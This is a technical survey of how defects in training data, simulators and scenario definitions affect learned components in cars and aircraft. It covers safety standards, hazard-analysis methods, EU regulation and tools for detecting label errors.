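# Inspecting training data, simulation databases and scenario definitions for defects in safety-critical machine learning

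## What a data defect is in a system that learns

Some vehicles, aircraft and medical devices contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour engineers fitted to examples instead of writing it as rules. In a car, it may find pedestrians in camera images for an emergency brake. In aviation, researchers are working on components that find the runway during landing. When a learned component makes a dangerous error, the cause may lie in the examples, in the simulator that produced some of them, or in the description of a test situation, even if the code contains no mistake.

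A data defect is a property of training, test or simulation data that can lead a learned component to behave unacceptably, or can hide such behavior. It can hide the behavior because engineers evaluate the component by running it on further examples and counting its mistakes, and a fault in those examples distorts the count.

### How a learned component is made

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) divides the lifecycle into four stages: managing the data, learning the model, verifying it and deploying it. Data management begins with collection, for instance by driving a camera car through a city. Engineers then convert the images to a common format, and people add labels. A label, or annotation, is the recorded correct answer for an example, such as a box drawn around a pedestrian. When recordings are too costly or too dangerous to make, engineers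 derive further examples from those they have.

In the learning stage, an algorithm adjusts the numerical values inside the model step by step to reduce the gap between the model's outputs and the labels, which are the algorithm's only source for what counts as a pedestrian.

Engineers keep three sets of examples apart. They use training data to train the model, and development data to compare versions of the model and choose the algorithm's settings. They use test data for neither purpose, so that the final score is evidence of how the model performs on new inputs. Ashmore and colleagues suggest that an independent team can hold the test data. The names vary between authors. AMLAS, a method from the University of York for arguing that a learned component is safe, uses the term "development data" for training data and "verification data" for test data.

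Examples can also come from a simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, built an openly published emergency braking system for pedestrians, trained its detector on simulator images and tested the braking in simulation too. Such work needs scenarios, which are described courses of events, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van. A logical scenario gives ranges for its parameters (a walking speed of 1 to 2 metres per second), and a concrete scenario gives exact values (1.4 metres per second). The simulator runs the concrete scenario. Engineers can save the resulting images as training examples, with labels computed by the simulator, or they can connect the whole system and check whether the vehicle brakes. Testing the whole system matters because many safety violations do not show up in tests of the model alone, as Borg and colleagues note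 from earlier research.

A scenario database holds scenarios from recorded driving, accidents or expert descriptions. A simulation database holds virtual environments, models of objects and sensors, settings and simulated runs. A mistake in either database can affect training, testing or both.

### Why a code review does not find the fault

Two pedestrian detectors can run the same code even if one was trained with a hundred night images and the other with a hundred thousand. They differ in millions of learned numbers, which no reviewer can read as a statement about pedestrians. Those numbers differ because the detectors learned from different examples.

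*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examines how machine learning fits the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, which covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. The standard assumes that developers can specify each component fully, so that they can check every refinement, from safety requirement down to code, against the specification above it. For a learned component, the training set takes the place of that specification, but a training set is always incomplete. A model's agreement with its training set also proves little, because the algorithm builds the model to match those examples as closely as the type of model and the algorithm allow. Since the training set serves as the specification, a wrongly labelled image becomes part of the requirement the model is built to meet.

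The three authors then reviewed the standard's 75 software techniques, 34 of which apply to single software units. They sorted these 34 by whether a developer could use them on a learned component as they stand, after adaptation, or not at all. About 40% fell into the last group, mainly techniques for reading and writing code. The rule against using one variable name for several purposes, for example, has no counterpart in a neural network. A code walk-through would need adapting, because people cannot follow the network's inner workings, while tests at the boundary values of an input carry over unchanged. The classification is the authors' own and concerns the 2011 edition, and the percentage counts techniques without measuring how much each contributes to safety.

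Salay and colleagues did not rule out learned components in cars. They argued that nobody can write a complete rule for recognising a pedestrian, so for such tasks the standard should require a specification of the training set, with measures of coverage, instead of a full specification of the task. Coverage is the share of a stated list of conditions or situations that a dataset or scenario database contains. They also doubted that better data alone would lower the error rate enough where the risk is highest, and recommended safeguards such as a second detector trained on different data.

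The later standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any malfunction, from the limits of a function that works as built. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to artificial intelligence, and *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes the resulting shift in focus from implementation to data and tooling. ISO 26262, in its second edition of 2018, remains the baseline for production vehicles, according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026). Code review is still useful because the software that trains the model and the computer that runs it can have ordinary bugs.

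### From a gap in the data to a dangerous vehicle

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, adapted an older scheme from dependable computing, in which a fault leads to an erroneous state and the erroneous state to a failure. His chain starts with a cause, such as a limitation of the training data or of the model's architecture. The cause produces an insufficiency, a lasting weakness in the trained model that may go unnoticed for a long time. The model gives a wrong output when a triggering condition, meaning an input of a certain kind, exposes the weakness. Most systems process the model's output further before they act on it, for instance by checking it for plausibility or comparing it with data from another sensor. Burton speaks of a safety-related failure, one that can lead to an unsafe action, only if this later processing fails to compensate for the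 error.

A hypothetical pedestrian detector is trained on 100,000 images, 1,000 of them taken at night. Errors on the night images add so little to the total training error that the algorithm can reach a good result without reducing them much. The scarcity of night images is the cause, and the detector's resulting weakness at finding dark figures against a dark background is the insufficiency. This weakness has no effect by day. One evening a person in a dark coat crosses an unlit road, which is the triggering condition, and the detector reports an empty lane. Later processing can bridge a gap of two or three frames if the detector found the person before and after, but not when the detector misses the person in every frame. Comparing the detector's output with radar might still have raised an alarm, but this car does not make that comparison, so it does not brake.

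Burton's analysis confirms the weakness in that account. Scattered errors are easier to filter out than consecutive ones, and there may be no effective remedy for missed objects during operation, so design-time measures matter more. His table for a pedestrian detector lists a balanced training set as a measure against poor generalisation.

The same shortage can also mislead the people who test the detector. Burton writes the safety requirement as a contract, A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)), which means that for every input i that meets the assumptions A about the surroundings, the system's output M(i) must satisfy the guarantees G. No one can prove this for every possible image, so the practical condition is a probability. At least an agreed share of the inputs that meet the assumptions must satisfy the guarantees, with each input weighted by how often it occurs in the operational design domain (ODD).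 The ODD is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather, light and speed, in which the system should work. Engineers never know those weights exactly, so they measure a failure rate on a sample, and the simple measure counts every example equally.

Suppose the detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 20% at night, the agreed limit is 2% overall, and no later processing corrects the misses. If 2% of the pedestrians in the test set appear at night, the measured rate is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 20%, or 1.38%, and the detector passes. On roads where a quarter of pedestrian encounters happen at night, the rate is 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 20%, or 5.75%. The measured rate is correct for the test set, but the test set has the same shortage of night-time pedestrians as the training set.

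### The kinds of defect

A defect can cause bad behaviour if it is in the training data, and hide bad behaviour if it is in the test data. Teams often draw both datasets from the same source.

Label errors are labels that are missing, badly placed or of the wrong class. Some come from carelessness, and others from cases without an obvious answer, such as Ashmore and colleagues' example of a person walking astride a bicycle, who could be labelled a pedestrian or a cyclist. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) describes manual labelling as a possible source of high error rates, which affect both the model's performance and the accuracy of its verification, and which may be higher for some classes of input than for others. If annotators tend to overlook distant pedestrians, a detector trained on their labels may learn to ignore them, and a test set labelled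 by the same annotators will count the misses as correct. Wrong labels in test data can also make a sound detector look worse than it is.

Conditions missing from the data both cause bad behaviour and hide it, as the night example shows. The gap may be a whole category, such as snow, or a combination, such as children at dusk in a dataset that has many examples of each separately. A large, varied dataset can also be wrong for its purpose. Ashmore and colleagues give the example of a collection of German road signs for a car that will drive in the United Kingdom.

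A misleading pattern is a regularity that holds in the examples but not in the world. If most pictures of one animal show snow, a model can score well by detecting snow. Ashmore and colleagues also give a less obvious example from medicine. Patient identifiers may have distinctive values for people whom doctors have already diagnosed, so a diagnostic model can use the identifier instead of the symptoms. A model that relies on such a pattern makes errors wherever the pattern doesn't hold, but tests won't reveal them if the test data come from the same hospital or camera as the training data, because the pattern holds there too.

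Leakage is overlap between training and test data that inflates test results. (Ashmore and colleagues use the word for training data containing information that the finished system will not have, as in the case of the patient numbers.) It arises easily in driving data because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. If one frame is in the training set and the next is in the test set, the test measures what the model has memorised. Leakage hides bad behaviour but does not itself cause it, although a team that trusts the inflated score may choose the worse of two models. AMLAS therefore asks for verification data that have not influenced the training in any way, which is stricter than requiring that the two sets share no images.

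A scenario definition is defective when it misstates the events, the ranges or the pass criterion. For example, a logical scenario with pedestrian speeds of up to 2 metres per second excludes a running child. Burton notes that "detect a pedestrian in the road" is incomplete as a criterion unless it specifies the distance, how much of the person may be out of view, and how many consecutive misses the system can tolerate. Using a wrong definition for tests hides a weakness in the system, and generating training images from the same definition may also create that weakness.

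Simulator faults can lie in the virtual environment, the models of objects and sensors, the settings or the simulator's own software. They cause bad behaviour if the simulator supplies training data and hide it if the simulator runs the tests. Borg and colleagues used one simulator for both purposes, so a single fault could have both effects. They report that synthetic training data particularly limited the validity of their negative examples, the images from which the detector should learn what is not a pedestrian. This is probably because a simulator contains only the objects that someone modelled, whereas a real street contains many other things that could be mistaken for a person. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* acknowledges that synthetic images reduce the risk of labelling mistakes, but they also raise the risk that the images or their distribution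 do not match the place where the system will work.

### Defects without failures, failures without defects

A data defect need not lead to a failure, because Burton's chain can stop at any step. The model may still work under the missing condition, the triggering input may never occur, or later processing may catch the error. For example, a detector trained without snow may still find people in snow if their outlines look much the same as in the training images.

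Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, make a related point about inputs during operation, using runway detection as their case. They call an input a threat if it could cause a failure, for instance because it lies outside the ODD or differs from the training data, and they stress that not every threat causes one. A model can also fail on inputs that closely resemble its training data, and some failures come from faults that leave no trace in the input. An unusual image that an inspector finds next to a failure is therefore only a possible cause.

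Failures can also have causes outside the data. The architecture may be unable to represent the task, the computer may malfunction, or a camera lens may crack. The world may also change after an adequate dataset has been completed. Even without these problems, a learned component has some error rate, and Salay and colleagues advise designers to assume that it will occasionally fail.

Training twice on the same data can produce different models, which makes it harder to identify the cause of a failure. If a team corrects a batch of labels, retrains the model and finds that the failure has gone, it cannot yet conclude that the correction fixed it, because retraining on the old labels might also have removed the failure.

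## Deciding what the data must contain

Before anyone inspects a dataset, someone has to write its dataset requirements, which are checkable statements of what the dataset must contain or how people must make it. Without them, an inspector who counts 1,000 night images in a dataset of 100,000 cannot tell whether 1,000 is too few, because that depends on whether the car will drive at night. "The training set shall contain at least 5,000 images of pedestrians on unlit roads" is a useful requirement because an inspector can count the images, while "The data shall be diverse" is too vague to check.

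### From the vehicle to the dataset

Engineers derive dataset requirements from the safety requirements on the whole vehicle and from the ODD. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) derives dataset requirements for a component that recognises stop signs.

Deciding what the data must contain begins with a safety analysis of the car, which determines how many stop signs it may miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing that figure by the number of signs along those miles gives the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. Each sign appears in many camera frames, so the engineers use the frame rate and the car's braking distance to work out how many detections the car needs and how early. They then require the learned component to detect a stop sign, in the right place, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. Further requirements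 limit the error in a sign's position to 1.2 metres and restrict false detections, since a car that brakes unnecessarily may be hit from behind.

Hawkins then translates these into something engineers can measure on a dataset. He chooses mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed signs, false detections and the overlap between predicted and labelled boxes. The component must reach 0.90 across four levels of rain, four of fog, four of glare, three of daylight, three of obscuration and three of damage to the sign.

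The dataset must meet five requirements. The images must resemble those from the car's own camera and show only signs that exist on UK roads. Each bounding box must contain the whole sign, even where a branch hides part of it. Every type of sign must have the same number of examples, and every viable combination of the listed conditions must occur. The equal-numbers rule applies to the development data. The test data instead include extra images of extreme conditions, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and low light.

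Hawkins checks a set of about 52,000 German images with 43 types of sign against this list of requirements and finds shortcomings. The team removes signs that do not exist in the UK, adds synthetic images of heavy rain because it is too rare in the data, and merges the warning signs for particular animals into one class because they are also too rare. Merging them is safe only if the car should react to all of these signs in the same way.

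Two of the requirements are weaker than they look. The conditions give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 1,728, combinations. Showing each of the 43 types of sign once in every combination would take 74,304 images, more than the whole set contains. The requirement covers only "viable" combinations, which lowers the number, but someone has to decide which combinations are viable. The labelling requirement is met by any box that contains the whole sign, even one twice as large as the sign, and a detector trained on such boxes could easily break the 1.2-metre limit.

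### The dataset lifecycle of ISO/PAS 8800

Hawkins follows ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which ISO published in December 2024 as a "publicly available specification", a type of document it can issue faster than a full international standard. Its catalogue entry already has the status "to be revised", and the Serbian standards institute lists a planned series under the same number, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, with a second part for the general requirements. The current edition sets no minimum number of images. ISO explains in the introduction that applications differ too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements on process or product.

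The document does require a dataset lifecycle. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes its steps from the viewpoint of Qualcomm, which makes chips for cars. The team first writes the dataset requirements. In the design step it plans where the data will come from, for example how many night drives it needs and which scenes it will simulate. During implementation it records, generates and labels the data. It then verifies the finished dataset by comparing it with the written requirements, and validates it by examining whether it serves its purpose in realistic use. A dataset can pass verification and fail validation if the requirements left something out. Maintenance continues after the vehicle is on the road, because roads, vehicles and clothing change.

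Engineers carry out safety analysis during the first three steps and add requirements where they find gaps. ISO/PAS 8800 also requires each dataset requirement to be traceable to a safety requirement on the AI system. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) extends this chain up to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, whose requirements shape the AI system's safety requirements and, through them, the dataset requirements. If a manufacturer later expands the ODD to include rural roads, its engineers can follow the chain to find the dataset requirements they must revisit.

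The standard lists nine properties that a team uses as prompts when writing requirements. The definitions below follow those of Abbaspour and colleagues, and the examples are invented.

| Property | Meaning | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Labels follow a written specification, and the team measures how often they are wrong | Many boxes cut off the pedestrian's legs |
| Completeness | The data contain all the listed conditions and the accompanying information | The ODD includes night driving, but the set has no night images |
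| Correctness | The data correspond to the real thing that they stand for | A badly calibrated camera makes people look too narrow |
| Independence | Training and test data share nothing that would inflate the test result | Neighbouring frames of one video are in both sets |
| Integrity | Storage and processing leave the data undamaged | A conversion program shifts every box by ten pixels |
| Representativeness | Conditions occur in proportions that fit the ODD | A quarter of encounters happen at night, but only 2% of the images show night |
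| Temporality | The data are recent enough for present use | The recordings are older than the first electric scooters |
| Traceability | Records show where the data came from and which model used them | Nobody knows which models learned from a faulty batch |
| Verifiability | Someone can check the data by an objective procedure | The requirement is "sufficiently varied weather", without a list |

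A dataset can be complete without being representative. A single night image could cover "night" on a list of conditions and still leave the proportions far from those on the road. Other documents divide data requirements differently. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021) calls for explicit consistency rules, such as that entries about the same object must agree throughout the dataset, and for checking the data against those rules.

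In a paper revised in April 2026, Abbaspour and colleagues examined how well nine published datasets, simulators, tools and studies document these properties. They counted a property as present only if the publication described a concrete mechanism or record. KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, three widely used collections of driving recordings, had explicit evidence for correctness, integrity, traceability and verifiability, but only partial evidence for accuracy, completeness and representativeness. Evidence for independence was partial in KITTI and absent in the other two. These gaps are in the documentation, so the data may be better than the papers show. A team using such a collection in a safety-related product would still have to produce the missing evidence.

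### Hazard analysis applied to data

A list of properties helps engineers remember to consider completeness, but they need other methods to find specific gaps, such as a lack of footage from unlit roads. To find these gaps, safety engineers adapt methods they have long used on machinery and chemical plants. Abbaspour and colleagues describe four of these methods and compare their strengths and weaknesses qualitatively.

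A hazard and operability study (**HAZOP**) starts from a written description of what should be true. A group of people who know the vehicle, the recordings and the labelling combine each part of the description with guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong". For each resulting deviation, they ask what could cause it, how it would affect the learned component and how anyone would notice it. The result is a worksheet of deviations and new requirements. The method takes a lot of work, its results depend on who takes part, and it doesn't estimate how likely a deviation is.

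Suppose the group starts with this requirement: the training set shall contain at least 5,000 images taken at night on unlit roads, each showing at least one pedestrian 10 to 60 metres away, with a box around every pedestrian.

With "no", the deviation is a data set without any pedestrians on unlit roads. The drivers of the camera car may have worked only day shifts, or they may have driven at night as planned and a program for removing unusable images deleted the dark ones. Neither the recording plan nor test data filtered by the same program would reveal the gap. The group therefore adds requirements that the team shall count the night images after the last processing step and that a person shall look through a sample of the deleted images. When the group applies "no" to the last part of the sentence, the deviation is an image of a pedestrian without a box, so the group also requires that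 a second person shall look at every night image without a box.

"Less" seems to mean fewer than 5,000 images, which a count would catch. The more interesting deviations don't change the total. Most pedestrians may be 10 to 20 metres away, because those are the ones people can see in the dark. A car at 80 km/h that brakes hard after half a second needs about 46 metres to stop, so a detector trained only on nearby pedestrians may detect distant ones too late. All 5,000 images may also come from a few dozen encounters, filmed at many frames per second. The group adds that each 10-metre distance band shall have at least 1,000 images and that no encounter shall contribute more than 20, which means at least 250 encounters.

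For "wrong", the group first considers the information attached to the images. If the recording computer was set to the wrong time zone, a picture from a bright summer evening may count as night. The group decides that "night" must depend on the position of the sun, calculated from place and time. The labels may also be wrong because an annotator overlooked a man in a dark coat, so the group requires two annotators to label each night image separately, on a brightened copy. Finally, the images may show the wrong pedestrians. If the company hired people to walk along the road and gave them reflective vests, the detector may learn to detect vests. The group adds a requirement for a minimum share of pedestrians in dark clothing without reflectors.

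The single sentence has led to eight further requirements, most of which concern faults that checking for the original count of 5,000 would have missed. The figures of 1,000 and 20 are still guesses, because HAZOP has no step for calculating them.

**Fault tree analysis** works backwards from a known hazard, such as a car that fails to brake for a pedestrian at night. Engineers ask which events could directly cause it, then what could cause each of those, until they reach causes in the data. They join the events with "and" or "or". The car fails to brake if the detector misses the person *and* the radar check raises no alarm. The detector misses the person if it was trained on too few night images *or* if its labels left out dark figures *or* if the lens is dirty. The tree shows which data problems can lead to the accident and which other safeguard would also have to fail.

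A fault tree can also be used to calculate a probability. If the detector misses one person in 1,000, the radar check fails once in 100 cases, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 100,000 cases. The failures may not be independent if, for instance, one team chose the conditions for both sensors and forgot the same ones. The probability that a given shortage of images will cause a miss is also rarely known. Abbaspour and colleagues note that trees become complex and that the hazard must be known in advance, so the method cannot identify new hazards.

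**Failure mode and effects analysis** (FMEA) works forward from possible faults to their consequences. The team lists the parts of a dataset or, in the process version, the steps by which people make it. For each one, they write down how it could go wrong, what would follow and which existing check would catch it. Traditionally, they then score severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores. A program that resizes images but not their bounding boxes might get 9 × 2 × 3, or 54, because the error is severe but obvious when the images are displayed. Annotators who skip distant pedestrians might get 8 × 6 × 7, or 336, so the team would deal with them first. The result is a ranked table of faults with a remedy for each. The table gets long, and because it covers faults one at a time, it misses interactions. For example, a few missing labels may do a great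 deal of harm if there are only 500 night images, but none if there are 50,000.

**STPA** (system-theoretic process analysis) treats an accident as a failure of control. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) contrasts this top-down approach with methods that start from the reliability of individual components. Analysts first identify the losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram showing who or what controls what, and with what feedback. Next, they ask when each control action would be unsafe because it is missing, incorrect, badly timed or of the wrong duration. Finally, they write scenarios that explain how this could happen.

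In a car, the braking command may be absent because the software has registered the lane as empty, and the scenario traces that error to the detector and its training data. The diagram can also include the people who make the dataset. Suppose a safety engineer adds night driving to the ODD, but the labelling company keeps working from the old instructions and has no way to report that dark images are hard to label. The dataset will be wrong even though no single file is broken. The analysts would therefore require a review of the labelling instructions after every change to the ODD. STPA produces many scenarios, and their quality depends on the experts. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* calls the approach "arguably more effective" than HAZOP for complex systems, but this is a judgement about the methods, not a count of the data defects each one finds.

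### A requirement with a number in it

Abbaspour and colleagues also show how to test a dataset against a finished requirement. The requirement is that the training and validation data for a component that assigns a class to every pixel must contain at least 10,000 annotated images. They choose test cases as software testers do, by dividing the possible inputs into groups that should give the same result and then trying values on either side of each limit. Sets of 11,000, 12,500 and 15,000 annotated images should pass, and sets of 5,000, 7,500, 9,000 and 9,999 should fail.

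The most useful case is a set of 11,000 images of which only 9,500 have annotations. The check detects the 1,500 unannotated frames and rejects the set, which a simple count of files would accept. However, it would accept a fully annotated frame with wrong labels, such as "road" for every pedestrian, or 10,000 nearly identical frames from one street. The published test cases also don't specify whether the check should accept a set of 11,000 images with 10,500 annotated, which contains the required 10,000 but also 500 unannotated frames.

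The example includes a limit of 70% for occlusion, the share of an object that something else hides. To check this limit, an inspector needs a recorded occlusion value for each object, and that value is an estimate. If one annotator puts a partly hidden cyclist at 65% and another at 75%, one estimate is below the limit and the other is above it.

The case is an illustration, not an audit of a real product, so it cannot show how many faults such checks find in practice. It does show that a precise number makes a requirement checkable but does not by itself make it relevant to safety, since a car does not become dangerous because its dataset has 9,999 images instead of 10,000. Hawkins has the opposite problem, because he can trace each dataset requirement to the car's behaviour but gives no minimum number of images for any of them.

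### What practitioners find difficult

For *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023), Heyn and colleagues interviewed 19 people from three car manufacturers, a supplier and an annotation company in seven group sessions between December 2021 and April 2022, then held a workshop to check the results. The participants lacked good measures of data quality and a clear definition of a good annotation. They also described unclear ways of working and problems in the business relations between the companies. These last two problems matter because the company that knows the safety requirement is often not the one that annotates the data. A manufacturer may ask for "all pedestrians", and the annotators must then decide whether that includes a person in a wheelchair, a reflection in a shop window or a face on a poster.

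*Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) appears to draw on the same interviews, since the numbers of people and companies match, so it is not independent confirmation. It also reports that practitioners found it hard to write requirements in advance and to derive data requirements from vehicle-level ones, and that they often relied on scenarios and ODD descriptions instead.

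*RE for AI in Practice* (2025), a newer interview study, focuses on annotation requirements and includes specialists from a data-labelling company. It reports difficulties such as ambiguous instructions, unusual cases and requirements that change during the work. In all these studies the researchers chose participants for their experience, so the answers show what kinds of problem occur but not how many projects have them.

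### What EASA, AMLAS and the AI Act require

AMLAS, the method from the University of York, groups dataset requirements under relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness, the four headings that Hawkins uses. It also requires a team to justify why its dataset requirements are enough to meet the safety requirements, keep a log of how it made the data, and explain any requirement that the finished data do not meet. AMLAS dates from 2021 and has no legal force.

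EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, gives more detail on the path that data take. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024), it asks applicants to define the parameters of the learned component's ODD and then write data quality requirements. These cover the origin of the data, the annotation process, accuracy and resolution, protection against corruption, completeness, representativeness and the independence of the training, validation and test sets. The concept paper is guidance, but in November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on proposed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07) as a step towards formal rules.

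Article 10 of the EU's AI Act (2024) is law, but it is worded more loosely than AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 and, unlike them, does not require each dataset requirement to be linked to a safety requirement. Data for high-risk systems must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Providers must look for gaps and for biases that could affect health and safety. They must also take account of where the system will be used, which would cover a car trained on German road signs but driven in Britain. None of the three texts sets a number of images or an acceptable share of wrong labels. Standards bodies are supplying some of the detail missing from Article 10. iTeh Standards' *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* presents a European technical report that adapts its quality measures from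 general standards such as ISO/IEC 5259-2.

The high-risk duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety law. The National Law Review reported the new dates in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

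Even then, Article 10 will not bind car manufacturers directly. The 2024 text exempts products under certain sector laws, including motor vehicles and unmanned aircraft, from most of the Act. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under the vehicle and aviation laws, so the data requirements will apply to carmakers only if the rules for approving vehicles include them. Medical devices are on a different list in the 2024 text, so Article 10 applies directly to a learned component in a device that needs assessment by an outside body before sale.

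## Checking labels for errors

A dataset that contains every required image can still produce a poor detector if its labels are wrong. To find such errors, teams can have people relabel all the images and compare the new labels with the old ones, or they can have a program rank the existing labels by how suspicious they look and review only the top of the list. Ranking takes much less work, but reviewers never see the errors that the program places near the bottom.

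Precision and detection rate measure how well a ranking works. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real errors, and the detection rate is the share of all real errors that the method flags. Reviewing more of the list raises the detection rate and usually lowers precision. Checking the flagged items is enough to measure precision, but measuring the detection rate requires knowing all the errors, which means labelling everything again. Researchers have often avoided that work by inserting errors into good labels and counting how many their method found. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled four widely used image datasets and then tested the ranking methods on the original annotators' real mistakes.

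### Where the detector and the labels disagree

Most ranking methods compare the labels with the output of a trained detector. For each object it finds, the detector returns a box, a class and a confidence between 0 and 1, which should reflect how likely the detection is to be right. If a detection matches no label, either the detector or the label is wrong. The usual measure of a match is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. Penquitt and colleagues treat a detection as unmatched if its IoU with every label of the same class is below 0.5.

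Reviewing every detection that matches no label would uncover nearly all the label errors in the KITTI driving images, but fewer than 2 in 100 of those detections point to an error. The simplest improvement is to sort them by the detector's confidence. A car detected with a confidence of 0.98 where nobody drew a box probably means a missing label, while one detected at 0.05 is more likely a shadow. Sorting can also bring up wrong classes and badly placed boxes, since these leave unmatched detections too. It cannot find a label with no object behind it, because the detector detects nothing there, or a person whom both the detector and the annotator missed.

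In *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection*, Schubert, Kahl and colleagues (2023) instead use the training loss, the number that training is designed to reduce. The loss is large where the detector's output and the label differ. Their method needs a two-stage detector, in which the first stage marks regions likely to contain an object and the second assigns a class and adjusts the box. Each stage has a class loss and a position loss, and the method adds up all four for every box. An unlabelled pedestrian causes a high loss in the first stage, which reports an object where the labels have only background. A wrong class raises the loss in the second stage, and a shifted box raises the position losses. The method also scores the labels, so it can flag a box drawn around empty road. But the loss is also high when the label is right and the detector is wrong,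 for instance on a cyclist half hidden by a bus. If the detector has memorised a wrong label, the loss on it will be low, so the method can miss the error.

Tkachenko, Thyagarajan and Mueller (2023), in *ObjectLab*, guard against memorising by training five copies of the detector. Each copy learns from four fifths of the images and then processes the remaining fifth. ObjectLab computes three kinds of score between 0 and 1, with low values for suspicious cases:

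- For overlooked objects, it takes each detection with a confidence above 0.95 and looks for a label of the same class nearby.
- For swapped classes, it lowers a label's score if a detection above 0.95 lies in almost the same place but has another class.
- For badly located boxes, it compares each label with the most similar overlapping detection of its own class.

ObjectLab then combines the box scores into one score per image. A simple average would hide one bad box among twenty good ones, and the minimum would depend on a single box. ObjectLab therefore uses a weighted average that gives a box with score q the weight e^(1−q). For scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, this gives 0.55, which is between the simple average of 0.67 and the minimum of 0.2. The image's final score is the cube root of the product of the three results.

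In COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, ObjectLab flagged a fire hydrant that annotators had missed and the detector had found with a confidence of 0.998. Its score for overlooked objects counts only detections above a high confidence threshold. In road images, an unlabelled man in a dark coat would not affect that score if the detector found him with a confidence of only 0.6. ObjectLab also misses most boxes drawn where there is no object, because it treats a label as well placed and gives it the best possible score when no detection of the same class overlaps it.

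MetaDetect adds a second model, which learns to predict from the detector's output whether a detection will match a label. Penquitt and colleagues use it to list possible label errors, starting with detections that the second model rates as correct but that match no label. Since this model learns from the labels under inspection, it can pick up the annotators' habits. If they never labelled people behind fences, it will probably rate detections of those people as false.

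### Learned rules for objects that move

The methods above treat each image separately. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier system, Fixy, which uses the fact that real objects persist from one moment to the next. The team built Fixy at Stanford and the Toyota Research Institute because commercial labelling companies were missing whole vehicles and auditing every recording cost too much.

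Fixy works on boxes in lidar data, the distance measurements of a laser scanner. It links boxes that overlap from one time step to the next into a track, which follows one object through the recording. Engineers write a few lines of code to compute a property such as a box's volume or an object's speed. Fixy then learns from existing labels how common each value is, so it treats 30 miles per hour as plausible for a vehicle but not 300. To find objects that labelers missed, it excludes every track that contains a human label and ranks the rest by plausibility. These remaining tracks come only from a detector.

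In the paper's example, a detector finds an unlabelled truck at two successive moments. The two volumes, 44.8 and 45.9 cubic metres, have plausibilities of 0.37 and 0.39, and the speed, 2 metres per second, has a plausibility of 0.21. The track's score is the average of the logarithms, (ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21) / 3, or −1.17. The score is useful only for comparing this track with others.

The team searched 46 scenes from a public dataset by the ride-hailing company Lyft and found objects missing from the labels in 32 of them. In each of the 32, at least one error was among Fixy's ten highest-ranked tracks. On average, 69% of the top ten were real errors, compared with 39% for a handwritten consistency rule whose results were ranked by detector confidence. On the institute's own recordings, the lead was much smaller, at 76% against 71%. The team measured the detection rate on a single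 15-second scene, where Fixy found 18 of 24 missing tracks.

Fixy also flagged a motorcycle that an earlier internal audit had missed. The motorcycle was close to the vehicle, but other vehicles hid it for all but a fraction of a second. In the tests Fixy discarded tracks with only one or two observations, so it would have missed the motorcycle if it had appeared even more briefly. Fixy also ranks objects higher the more they resemble what annotators have labelled before, so an unusual object, such as a wheelchair with a trailer, might never reach a reviewer.

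### Asking a model that can describe images

In *AutoVDC*, Vasa, Ramadwar and colleagues (2025) tested at Mercedes-Benz whether vision-language models, which can answer questions about a picture, can take over part of the review. In the first stage, an ordinary detector flags every label and every confident detection that has no counterpart with an IoU of at least 0.65. In the second, a program draws the suspicious box on the image, cuts out the surroundings and asks the model whether the box contains the named object and fits it well enough. Because the first stage also flags labels without a matching detection, AutoVDC can find labeled boxes that contain no object.

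To test AutoVDC, the researchers inserted errors into about 30% of the labels in a KITTI test set. Among the errors that reached the second stage, Gemini Flash 2.0 and GPT-4.1 recognised about 95% of the wrong classes but only 65% and 59%, respectively, of the misplaced boxes. DeepSeek-VL2 recognised 99% of the missing labels but only 1% of the misplaced boxes. The researchers then trained an open model, Llama 3.2 Vision, on further inserted errors with a written reason for each answer, and its recognition of misplaced boxes rose from 14% to 90%. With this model, AutoVDC as a whole found 92% of the inserted errors at a precision of 94%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may need less training to judge a box's position.

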